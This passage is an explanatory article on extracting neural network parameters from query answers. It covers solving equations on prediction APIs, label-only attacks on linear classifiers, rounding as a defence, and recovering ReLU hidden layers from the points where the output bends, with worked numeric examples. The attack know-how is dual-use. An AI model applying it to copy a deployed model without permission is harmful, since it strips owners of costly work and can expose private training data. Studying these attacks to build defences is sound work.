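# Recovering a neural network's parameters by solving equations and exploiting its structure

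## What an attacker can see and what counts as recovering a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters, which then determine what the network computes. Owners often let outsiders use a trained network without revealing its parameters. A customer submits an input, called a query, and receives the network's answer. Parameter extraction means trying to compute the parameters from such answers, or from some other partial view of the network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to mathematicians and cryptographers of the early 1990s. Work on it became steady around 2016, when an attack on commercial prediction services succeeded.

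Most of the research concerns a plain design, the fully connected network with ReLU activations. Its input x is a list of numbers, for instance the pixel values of an image. Layer i multiplies the numbers that reach it by a matrix of weights Aᵢ and adds a vector of biases bᵢ. Between layers every number passes through the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With two hidden layers (the layers before the final one) the whole function is

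f(x) = A₃ σ(A₂ σ(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

A neuron consists of one row of a hidden layer's weight matrix, the matching bias and the ReLU that follows. The architecture is the number of layers and the size of each. For example, "784-32-1" means 784 inputs, a hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output. The hidden layer alone has 784 × 32 weights and 32 biases, or 25,120 parameters.

Without the ReLUs, the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and 785 well-chosen queries would fully determine the resulting function of 784 inputs. The ReLUs make f piecewise linear. It is linear wherever the same neurons are on, and it bends at the critical points, where a neuron switches on or off. Most of the attacks work by finding those bends.

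A classifier's final outputs are raw scores called logits, one per class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The label is the class with the largest logit.

Owners keep parameters secret partly because training can take months and cost millions of dollars, as Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) note in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. The other reason is safety, since someone who holds the parameters of a spam filter can calculate which small changes will get a message past it. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) add that full access has let researchers reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, and that an attacker could extract credit card numbers from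 a language model whose training text contained them. They also considered cryptographic protocols for "secure inference", which let a client query a network while hiding its parameters but do not hide what the answers reveal.

### What comes back from a query

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out a scale of the answers an attacker may get to a query, which later papers still use: the label alone, the label with its probability, the probabilities of the top k classes, the probabilities of all classes, and the logits. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of log₂K bits for a label from K classes, so with ten classes a label carries at most about 3.3 bits. Ten logits in 64-bit arithmetic take up 640 bits.

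Researchers have mostly studied those two extremes. In the raw-output setting, the attacker sees the network's numerical outputs at high precision. In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the predicted class. A complete list of probabilities is nearly as useful as the logits, since the softmax removes only a constant added to all of them. The bends also remain visible after the softmax, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues can run their attack on either logits or probabilities. Access to only the top scores matters mainly for commercial language models, where an interface may return log-probabilities for a few likely tokens (words or pieces of words).

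Some attackers can see more than a network's outputs. In 2019, Milli and colleagues described an attack in which each query also returns the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. The same year, Batina and colleagues inferred a network's weights from the power a microprocessor used while evaluating it. Such physical leakage is called a side channel. Jagielski and colleagues consider access to it much stronger than the access other extraction papers had assumed, though they recovered two-layer networks more faithfully with ordinary queries.

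The difficulty also depends on who picks the inputs. Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that, given a fixed list of inputs and outputs, even deciding whether a three-neuron network could have produced those outputs is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Canales-Martínez and colleagues observe that an attacker who chooses the inputs is unlikely to face this worst case. The attacks in both settings rely on choosing the inputs.

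In 2020, Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real-valued input, and receives the complete output of a ReLU network that computes in 64-bit arithmetic. They considered only the ReLU assumption fundamental. Later attacks usually still assume a known architecture, in both the raw-output and hard-label settings, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists full knowledge of it among the attacker's resources.

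The assumption that the attacker knows the network's architecture matters less than it used to. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats the recovery of layer sizes as settled for fully connected networks. It then removes the assumption for convolutional networks, which slide one small filter across an image, by working out the filter's size and spacing from the pattern of zeros in the recovered weight vectors. The requirement that the attacker can submit arbitrary real numbers as inputs looks harder to meet in practice. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 values per pixel, which is too coarse for the tiny steps that most of these attacks take.

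### When two networks count as the same

No attacker can be sure of recovering the exact parameters that training produced, however good their access to inputs and outputs. For example, a neuron with weights (2, −1), bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 computes 2·3 − 1 − 1 = 4 on the input (3, 1). The ReLU leaves the 4 unchanged, so the neuron contributes 3·4 = 12 to the next layer. Halving the weights and bias and doubling the outgoing weight gives (1, −0.5), −0.5 and 6. The neuron then computes 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and still contributes 12. The two versions agree on every input because the ReLU, σ, satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for any positive c.

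Each neuron has this freedom separately. Swapping two neurons along with their outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. Canales-Martínez and colleagues mention other changes that preserve the function, such as merging two neurons with identical weights and biases, or deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

Scaling by a negative factor does change the network's output. If we flip every sign in the example, to (−2, 1), 1 and −3, the neuron computes −4 on the same input. The ReLU turns that into zero, and the contribution of 12 is lost. An attacker who has found a neuron's weights up to an unknown factor can therefore ignore the factor's size but must learn its sign. The sign is only one bit per neuron, but finding it in deep networks took a great deal of computation.

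These freedoms save the attacker little work. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) counts a network's parameters as if they were the bits of a secret key. A network with m parameters has 64m bits, but the attacker doesn't need to recover 64n of them because its n neurons can be rescaled. For one 784-128-1 network in the literature, m is 100,480 and n is 128, so this reduces the number of bits to recover by about 0.13%.

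The realistic goal is therefore functionally equivalent extraction, the recovery of a network that gives the same outputs as the target. Computers round their results, so the definition needs a tolerance. Carlini and colleagues call two networks f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for x drawn from S,

Pr( |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may exceed ε. If δ = 0, the bound holds everywhere in S, and if ε is also 0, the two functions are identical there. On the 784-128-1 network, their 2020 attack achieved ε = 2^−24.7 (about 4 × 10⁻⁸) with δ = 0.

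Such a figure is hard to verify. For δ = 10⁻⁹, the 2020 team ran both networks on a billion inputs and compared the outputs. Sampling can't establish the δ = 0 case, and Jagielski and colleagues had already shown that testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard even with both sets of weights. The 2020 team therefore computed an upper bound. They matched each extracted neuron to its original, rescaled it to fit, and calculated how much the remaining differences could grow through the layers. The matching failed for some networks that agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on the sampled inputs, which led the team to suspect that ReLU networks have more equivalent forms than reordering and rescaling produce. Theorems on identifiability address which other forms can exist.

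The formula needs to change in the hard-label setting because doubling all the logits, or adding the same quantity to each, leaves every label the same. Chen and colleagues study networks with a single output, where the label reveals only whether that output is positive, so they require g(x) to be close to c·f(x) for some fixed positive c. For several classes, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) replaces the comparison of outputs with the probability that both networks choose the same label on inputs from a stated distribution. This is a weaker standard, and the probability means little without knowing the distribution. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* keeps the 2020 formula for label-only attacks, although the formula strictly makes sense only once a convention fixes the scale that the labels leave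 undetermined.

### The network as a cipher

Carlini and colleagues opened their 2020 paper by claiming that model extraction is "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise". A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the analyst picks plaintexts, uses the resulting ciphertexts to choose more, and tries to compute the key. In parameter extraction, the network's parameters take the place of the key and queries take the place of plaintexts.

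The network and the cipher also have similar internals. Both alternate linear steps that contain the secret with nonlinear steps that are publicly known. The nonlinear steps are small substitution tables in the cipher and ReLUs in the network. Chen and colleagues similarly compare the network's raw output to a whole ciphertext and a label to one property of that ciphertext. The 2020 attack also takes its method from cryptanalysis. Differential attacks on ciphers compare the outputs for pairs of inputs that differ in a controlled way, and the 2020 attack does this to a network one layer at a time, much as an analyst removes a cipher's rounds one at a time.

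The analogy between networks and ciphers has gaps, several of which its proponents concede. A cipher counts as broken once someone can tell its output from random noise, whereas an attacker on a network is interested only in the parameters. Networks also tend to map a large input to a few numbers, so many inputs share an output. No cipher can allow this, because the recipient must be able to decrypt the message.

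The largest practical difference is that networks compute with real numbers and ciphers with bits. This hurts the attacker because rounding errors in the first recovered layer spoil the equations for the next. It also helps, because a small change to a network's input changes the output in proportion, except near a bend, so the attacker can measure slopes. Cipher designers take great care that changing one bit of the plaintext scrambles the whole ciphertext, but people design ordinary networks for accuracy, with no such goal in mind. Cryptographers needed decades to learn how to build ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be very surprising if networks withstood similar attacks by accident.

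A network's size does not protect it either, because an attacker can use the bends in its output to recover one neuron at a time. The 784-128-1 example has a "key" of more than six million bits, compared with 128 or 256 for a standard cipher, so guessing it all at once is infeasible.

### Copying without solving

A much more common way to copy a model is distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the original's outputs without solving for any of its parameters. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes that the imitator does not always need to know the original's architecture. Distillation can also work with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 queries and a stock of unlabelled images to copy a network that classified small photographs with 95.75% accuracy. Their copy reached 93.29%, which is good enough for someone who just wants a working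 classifier.

A copy made by training is still a different function from the original. The same team tested how closely training can reproduce a network under ideal conditions. They trained copies with the victim's setup, including its random seeds, so that only small irregularities in graphics processors could cause differences. The copies agreed with the original on 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. A functionally equivalent network would agree on practically all of both.

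Conversely, a reconstruction can agree closely with the victim even when the attacker hasn't found the parameters. Biswas and colleagues combined partial extraction with training on labels, and on two small networks their reconstructions matched the victim on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 fresh inputs. They disclose that their extraction had privileged access to the victim's internals. When they withheld the true weights from the search for the neurons' signs, the signs it found were less accurate, but the finished network's predictions still agreed well with the victim's because training had masked the errors.

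In a joint advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" in September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. They said the companies had collected billions of tokens over millions of requests. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to its scale, the evasion of access rules and the taking of restricted capabilities.

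The agencies also use the word "extraction", but for capabilities such as reasoning and coding. The campaigns they describe collected text generated by the American models to use as training data. A developer who trains on this text gets a separate network, which need not have the same number of parameters as the original, let alone the same values.

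## Solving equations against commercial prediction services, 2016

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML were selling machine learning as an online service. A customer uploaded data, the company trained a model on it, and the customer's programs could then query the model. Amazon and Google did not let anyone download the finished model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that users could often compute a model's parameters anyway, because these services returned a precise probability along with each label. The paper won a Test of Time Award at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, according to the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*.

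### From a probability to a linear equation

The easiest target is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions and in effect a network with no hidden layer. An input x consists of d numbers, called features. The model multiplies them by d weights w, adds a bias β, and turns the resulting score z into a probability p:

z = w·x + β

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula can be run backwards. Solving it for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so each answer from the service becomes an equation

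w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

The equation is linear in w and β, the only values the attacker doesn't know. These contain d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if the resulting equations are linearly independent, which they almost always are when the queries are chosen at random. The attacker can send all the queries in a single batch because none depends on the answer to another.

For example, the attacker queries a model with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5 at three points. The table gives the score the attacker computes from the full probability and from the same probability rounded to two decimals.

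| Query | Probability | Score z | Rounded probability | Score from rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.442 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

At (0, 0) the weights contribute nothing, so the first score is the bias, 0.5. Subtracting the bias from the second score gives the first weight, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and subtracting it from the third gives the second weight, −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. Using the rounded answers instead gives weights of about (1.95, −0.98) and a bias of 0.49.

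Most of the error in the first weight comes from the query at (1, 0). The logistic curve is flat where the probability is near 0 or 1, so a small error in the probability there becomes a large error in the score. At (3, 0) the probability would be 0.9985, which rounds to 1.00 and gives no usable equation. A careful attacker therefore avoids inputs on which the model is very confident.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on logistic regressions they had trained on six data sets. It took 41 queries on average and at most 113, for a model with 112 features. Every extracted model gave the same labels as its target on all the inputs they tried, and the probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, extracting each model would have cost less than ten cents.

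BigML and Google let a model's owner charge other users for predictions, so anyone who wanted more than d + 1 predictions would save money by extracting the model first. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on. A company that trained models cheaply and hoped to earn the cost back from prediction fees could lose those fees if its customers extracted the models.

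### The attacks on Amazon

The team then tried the method on live services, attacking only models that they had trained on public data sets in their own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's models. The experiments therefore do not show whether anyone had stolen a paying customer's model. The team told the affected companies about the results in February 2016.

The first Amazon model used 64 features to sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The team had switched off some of Amazon's automatic processing of the inputs. They used 650 queries, one for each unknown parameter, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

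By default, Amazon's service sorted each numerical feature, such as a person's age, into bins that held equal shares of the training data, and the model had a separate weight for each bin. An attacker who doesn't know where the bins begin and end can't write down the equations. Tramèr and colleagues found the bin edges by varying one feature at a time and narrowing down the values at which the output jumped. The edges also reveal something about how values were distributed in the private training data.

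Amazon accepted queries with missing features, which it treated as zeros. This made the rest of the attack easier because, once the attacker knew the bias, a query with a single feature gave an equation with one unknown weight. For a model that predicted income from census data, finding the bins and solving the equations took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents. Both extracted models agreed with their targets on every input tested.

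Amazon's documentation left out some details the attackers needed, including how the service handled missing features. They guessed these details, extracted a model based on the guess, and checked it against the service's answers. An attacker can test many such guesses on one set of stored answers, without sending more queries.

Decision trees classify an input through a series of branching questions. The team extracted them from BigML by using the confidence values it returned to tell the branches apart.

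### Several classes and a hidden layer

With more than two classes, the model computes a score zᵢ = wᵢ·x + βᵢ for each class i and passes the scores through the softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_c))

Each of the c probabilities now depends on the parameters of every class, and the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically. Their program started with a guess at the parameters, compared the resulting probabilities with those the service had returned, and adjusted the guess to shrink the mismatch. With a small penalty on large parameters, the mismatch for this kind of model is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and the search reaches that point from any starting guess. For a softmax model with 105 features, five classes and 530 parameters, 530 queries and about three seconds of computing gave a copy that matched the original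 on every test. Half as many queries gave 99.96% agreement on test data.

For the softmax, these equations can be solved analytically, although the paper describes them as having no analytic solution. Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives a linear equation again, ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ. With precise probabilities, 106 independent queries would determine all the differences between the classes' parameters, and the probabilities depend only on these differences.

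No such trick works once the model has a hidden layer, because the first layer's weights are then inside a nonlinear function whose output is multiplied by the second layer's unknown weights. The team tested the numerical approach on a 2,225-parameter network with 105 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and five classes. The following table shows how often the copy gave the same label as the target on held-out test data and on random inputs.

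| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The errors in the first row occur even though there are more equations than unknowns. Five probabilities that add up to one contain four independent numbers, so 1,112 queries supply 4,448 equations, about twice the number of unknowns. That would be plenty for a linear system, but here the mismatch is no longer convex, so the search can get stuck.

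To see why the mismatch isn't convex, suppose that some set of parameters fits all the answers perfectly. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their outgoing weights, gives a second set that fits just as well. If the mismatch were convex, every set of parameters on the straight line between these two would also fit perfectly. But halfway along that line the two neurons have identical weights, so the network in effect has only 19 different neurons. These usually can't reproduce what 20 did, so the mismatch rises between the two solutions. A surface with several valleys can also have shallow ones, where every small adjustment makes the fit worse even though a better fit exists elsewhere.

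The method thus closely imitates a network but isn't guaranteed to recover its parameters. Even the best result in the table shows only that the copy and its target agree on labels. With more queries, an average of 54,100 per network across the data sets with several classes, the copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. Recovering the hidden neurons themselves required a different method, which uses the bends that ReLUs create in the network's output.

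Knowing the model's type, and therefore which equations to solve, also helps a great deal. The team extracted the 530-parameter softmax model a second time, pretending not to know its type and fitting a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. With ten times as many queries, this copy agreed on 99.5% of labels, and its probabilities were off by about 0.01, compared with less than 10⁻⁷ for the copy with the right form.

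An imperfect copy is good enough for some purposes, such as reconstructing faces from a face-recognition model. To do this, an attacker searches for the image that the model most confidently assigns to a given person. For a model trained on 40 people, running the search by querying the original model would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues first made an approximate copy with 41,216 queries, a tenth of the model's parameter count. They then ran the search on the copy, using their own computer, and the faces looked the same as those from the original model.

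### When the service returns only a label

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) had already shown how to recover a linear classifier, which decides by whether w·x + β is positive, from its labels alone. Withholding probabilities, an obvious defence, therefore does not stop every attack.

The earlier example, with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5, illustrates their method. The attacker starts with a positive input, say (0, 0), and a negative one, say (−1, 0). These differ only in the first feature, and the input with the larger value is positive, so the first weight must be positive. Labels don't reveal the overall scale, so the attacker can set this weight to 1. Repeatedly halving the interval between the two inputs locates the boundary at (−0.25, 0), so the bias is 0.25 on this scale.

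The attacker next moves one unit further into the negative region, to (−1.25, 0), where the score is −1. The label flips when the attacker lowers the second feature to −2. That change raises the score by 1, so the feature's weight is −0.5. The result, (1, −0.5) with bias 0.25, is exactly half the true parameters and gives the same label for every input. If the model has more features, the attacker finds each remaining weight the same way. Each extra digit of precision takes only a few more queries.

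Lowd and Meek considered spammers, who want the smallest change that will get a message past a filter and don't need a copy of the filter itself. Spam filters often record only whether each word is present, so an attacker can't adjust a feature gradually to approach the decision boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete. A spammer can still find a disguise that changes at most twice the minimum number of words. They tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and judged the number of queries reasonable.

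In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs when the service returns only labels, without probabilities. On their logistic regressions, the Lowd–Meek attack needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations with the probabilities. They also trained a copy on the labels, choosing each new batch of queries where the current copy was least certain. The copy reached 99% agreement with the original model after 827 queries.

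The Lowd–Meek attack doesn't apply to models with more than two classes, so the team trained copies of those models instead. Softmax models took 26,000 queries on average to reach 99.9% agreement, roughly 100 times as many as with probabilities. For networks with a hidden layer, 108,200 queries on average gave 99.16% agreement on test data, and choosing the queries cleverly hardly helped. The team doubted that an attack needing even more queries would save money over paying for predictions, though someone trying to evade a fraud detector may not care about the cost. The copies imitate the original models, much as those made by distillation do. Other researchers only later worked out how to compute a deep network's parameters from labels.

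### Rounding the probabilities

A service could also round the probabilities it returns. When the 2016 team rounded the outputs of softmax models to four or five decimals, the attack worked as well as before. BigML already reported only five decimals, so its rounding gave these models no protection. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used labels alone.

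The two-dimensional example suggests why rounding does so little harm to the copied labels. All three recovered parameters were about 2% too small, and shrinking them all by the same proportion doesn't move the boundary between the labels. Rounding errors aren't usually this uniform, but the attacker can also reduce them by spacing the queries further apart. Querying (−1, 0) as well as (1, 0) and halving the difference between the two scores gives a first weight of 1.98 instead of 1.95, even though both answers have only two decimals.

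Rounding a model's answers can make an attack less precise without preventing it. One example involves LORIS, a logistic regression that predicts whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy, which anyone can query on a US government website. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) reconstructed its coefficients from the site's rounded probabilities to find out which groups of patients had supplied the training data. With the reconstructed coefficients, their test gave the true training group a score of 0.99 out of 1, but it also gave 0.81 to a group that LORIS's developers had held back for testing. With the exact coefficients, which the developers had published, the held-back group scored below 0.001.

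Rounding can erase the tiny output changes that some attacks measure, so it seems a stronger defence against those attacks. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Noman and colleagues in which rounding disrupted the standard attack on ReLU networks until the attacker measured slopes over longer intervals.

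*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) measures the same effect in a network without sharp bends. The attack estimates how the output curves, and the rounding error in that estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the step size. With outputs rounded to four decimals, the score for recovering the directions of the weights rose from 0.33 at a step of 0.01 to 0.92 at a step of 0.30. The result covers only one target network, but it is a good reason to distrust any test of rounding that keeps the attacker's step fixed.

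Liang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, used distillation to copy commercial services that recognise facial expressions or judge the tone of a text. They concluded that returning less precise scores weakened the attack, but not enough to protect the services. Even with full-precision scores, the copies were much less exact than those made by solving equations for a logistic regression. On one set of face images, the distilled copies agreed with Amazon's service 64% of the time and with Microsoft's 84%.

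Tramèr and colleagues also considered differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that a model reveals little about any one record in its data. It was never meant to protect the parameters. They gave the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero, which is perfectly private but still lets an attacker recover the zeros by solving the equations.

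## Recovering one hidden layer from the points where its output bends

Tramèr and colleagues fitted all of a network's parameters at once, and their search could get stuck because the neurons' parameters interact. If the network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, an attacker can recover the neurons one at a time. The output bends wherever a neuron switches on, and each bend depends only on the weights into and out of that neuron.

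### A function made of flat pieces

Take a small network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5)

A neuron that is off adds nothing to the gradient, the rate at which f changes along each input. A neuron that is on adds its outgoing weight times its row of weights, which is 3·(2, −1) = (6, −3) for the first neuron and 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2) for the second. Each neuron can be on or off, so the plane of inputs has four regions.

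| First neuron | Second neuron | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | (0, 0) |
| off | on | (2, 2) |
| on | off | (6, −3) |
| on | on | (8, −1) |

Within a region the gradient is constant, so the graph of f is flat there, like one face of a cut stone. Two regions meet along the line where one neuron's input is zero. With d inputs, this border is a hyperplane, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions. Crossing it changes one neuron's contribution and leaves the others as they were. If neuron i has weight row wᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, subtracting the gradients on the two sides gives

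gradient (neuron on) − gradient (neuron off) = aᵢwᵢ

The equation holds for any number of hidden neurons, as long as only one of them switches between the two measurements. The attacker therefore has to find a critical point and measure close to it.

### Searching along a line

To find critical points, the attacker picks a random line through the space of inputs and looks for changes in the output's slope along it. A hidden neuron's input changes at a constant rate along the line, so it passes through zero exactly once unless the line runs parallel to the neuron's border. A long enough random line therefore crosses the border of every neuron in the layer.

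Suppose the line is x = (−5, 0) + t(6, 1). The inputs to the two neurons are then 11(t − 1) and 7t, and the output along the line is

f = 33 ReLU(t − 1) + 14 ReLU(t)

Its slope is 0 up to t = 0, then 14 up to t = 1, and 47 after that. The attacker doesn't know this formula but can measure the slope anywhere with two nearby queries. At t = −2 and t = 3 the slopes are 0 and 47, so at least one bend lies in between. At the midpoint, t = 0.5, the slope is 14, which differs from both, so each half contains a bend. In the right half, the slope at t = 1.75 is 47, so a bend lies between 0.5 and 1.75. This repeated halving, called bisection, narrows the interval to about a millionth of its original length in 20 rounds.

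Jagielski and colleagues found a shortcut. If an interval contains only one bend, the output there consists of two straight segments that meet at the bend. The values and slopes measured at t = 0.5 and t = 3 give the lines 14t and 47t − 33, which cross at t = 1 at a height of 14. A query at t = 1 also returns 14, which confirms the bend. Over the whole interval from −2 to 3, the lines from the two ends cross at about t = 0.70 at a height of 0, but the true output there is about 9.8. The interval must therefore have more than one bend, so the attacker splits it and tries again. Each attempt takes five queries and, when it succeeds, locates the bend to 20 bits or more.

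Either search can miss bends that cancel out. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an example with three neurons. One version is ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 2.001) − ReLU(2x − 4.001), which is zero except for a tiny bump between 2 and 2.001. Unless a query lands on the bump, every slope the attacker measures is zero. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) uses a similar bump to prove that no fixed, finite list of inputs can distinguish all ReLU networks, since a bump can always fit between the inputs.

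The early attacks on one hidden layer avoided this problem by assuming that the neurons' weight rows are linearly independent. Different neurons' contributions then can't cancel, so every region has its own gradient. The assumption is reasonable for a small layer whose input is a 784-pixel image, but it fails whenever a layer has more neurons than inputs.

### From a bend to a neuron

The bend at t = 1 is the point (1, 1). The gradient is (8, −1) on one side of it and (2, 2) on the other. An attacker who sees only outputs estimates both gradients by finite differences, changing one input slightly and dividing the change in output by the size of the step.

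The difference between the gradients is (6, −3). This is the first neuron's row multiplied by its outgoing weight, and the attacker can't yet separate the two. Dividing by the first entry removes the outgoing weight and leaves the ratios (1, −0.5). The bias follows from the critical point, where the neuron's input is zero:

1·1 − 0.5·1 + b = 0, so b = −0.5

The true row and bias are exactly twice these values, and the outgoing weight can make up for the difference.

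The second neuron causes the other bend, at t = 0, which is the point (−5, 0). The gradients on its two sides are (2, 2) and (0, 0), so the ratios are (1, 1) and the bias is 5.

With the hidden layer in hand, only the output layer is missing:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5) + a₂ ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5) + c

The attacker can now calculate both ReLUs for any input, so each query gives a linear equation in a₁, a₂ and c. Queries from the search supply enough equations:

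- At (−5, 0) both ReLUs are zero and the output is 0, so c = 0.
- At (1, 1) the output is 14 = 7a₂, so a₂ = 2.
- At (13, 3), which is t = 3, the output is 108 = 11a₁ + 21·2, so a₁ = 6.

The recovered network is 6 ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5) + 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5), which equals the original for every input. In a larger network, the attacker collects more equations than unknowns and solves them by least squares, which averages out some of the measurement error.

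### Why a bend doesn't reveal the sign

This calculation divides by the first entry, so it always produces a row that begins with 1, even though the true row might begin with a negative number. The attacker therefore knows where the first neuron's border is, but not on which side of it the neuron is active.

Write u for the first neuron's input, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. Flipping the signs of its weights and bias replaces ReLU(u) with ReLU(−u), and for every u

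ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u

If u is 4, both sides are 0, and if u is −4, both are 4. The two versions of the neuron therefore differ only by a linear term, which has no bend. Near (1, 1) the output of the example network can be written in two ways:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(u) + 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 10

f(x) = 3 ReLU(−u) + 8x₁ − x₂ + 7

Both signs give the same values and gradients on each side of the border. The remaining neurons could in principle supply the linear part that either sign requires, so no query near the critical point can determine which sign is correct.

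Queries further away can reveal a wrong sign. If the attacker chooses the wrong sign for the first neuron and solves for the output layer with the same three queries, the result is a₁ = 6, a₂ ≈ 6.71 and c = −33. This wrong network still predicts the correct output of 7 at t = 0.5, but at t = −2 it gives 66 instead of 0. Two neurons have only four combinations of signs to test this way, but 32 neurons have more than four billion, so the attacker needs a better method even for a small layer.

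### Gradients from model explanations

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) developed this approach for an attacker who doesn't have to estimate gradients. Some explanation tools show which pixels of an image mattered most to a prediction. The simplest such picture, called a saliency map, is the gradient. A company that offers raw gradients as explanations reveals a linear model in one query, since the gradient of w·x with respect to x is w.

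For a network with one hidden layer, the team proved that about h log h gradient queries are enough to recover it, where h is the number of hidden neurons. They assumed that the network has no biases and that the rows of the hidden layer's weight matrix are linearly independent. The number of queries doesn't depend on d, the number of inputs, because each gradient contains d numbers. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs needs about d queries to estimate one gradient, so the total rises by a factor of roughly d.

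The proof has to show that two kinds of failure are unlikely. Two bends might be too close together to separate, or a bend might be too far along the line for the search to reach. For a random line, the team showed that the probability of a given neuron's bend lying beyond t = ±l is at most 2/(πl). They searched as far as l = h². With h = 32 neurons, l is 1,024, and the probability of missing at least one bend this way is at most about 2%.

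They determined the signs by including both versions of each neuron, ReLU(z·x) and ReLU(−z·x), in the equations for the output layer, which gives 2h unknown coefficients. With suitable queries, the solution is unique and gives the wrong version of each neuron a coefficient of zero, so the attacker doesn't have to test combinations of signs.

In their experiments, Milli and colleagues used a different method that also works on other kinds of network. They trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. For two larger image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Some tools average the gradients over several noisy versions of the input to make clearer pictures, but this gave almost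 no protection against copying. These experiments support the warning about explanations, but they don't test the algorithm for recovering weights.

In later work by Miura and colleagues, gradients also reduced the number of queries needed, from 20 million to 2.5 million, to train a copy that was 81% accurate on small photographs. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review this study in *SoK*, along with 24 others on attacks that use explanations. They argue that calling a service that provides explanations a "black box" understates how much it reveals.

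### The same attack with ordinary queries

Jagielski and colleagues made the method work without access to gradients. They assumed that the attacker sees the logits in 64-bit precision and that the network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs. In their experiments, it had at least 100 fewer.

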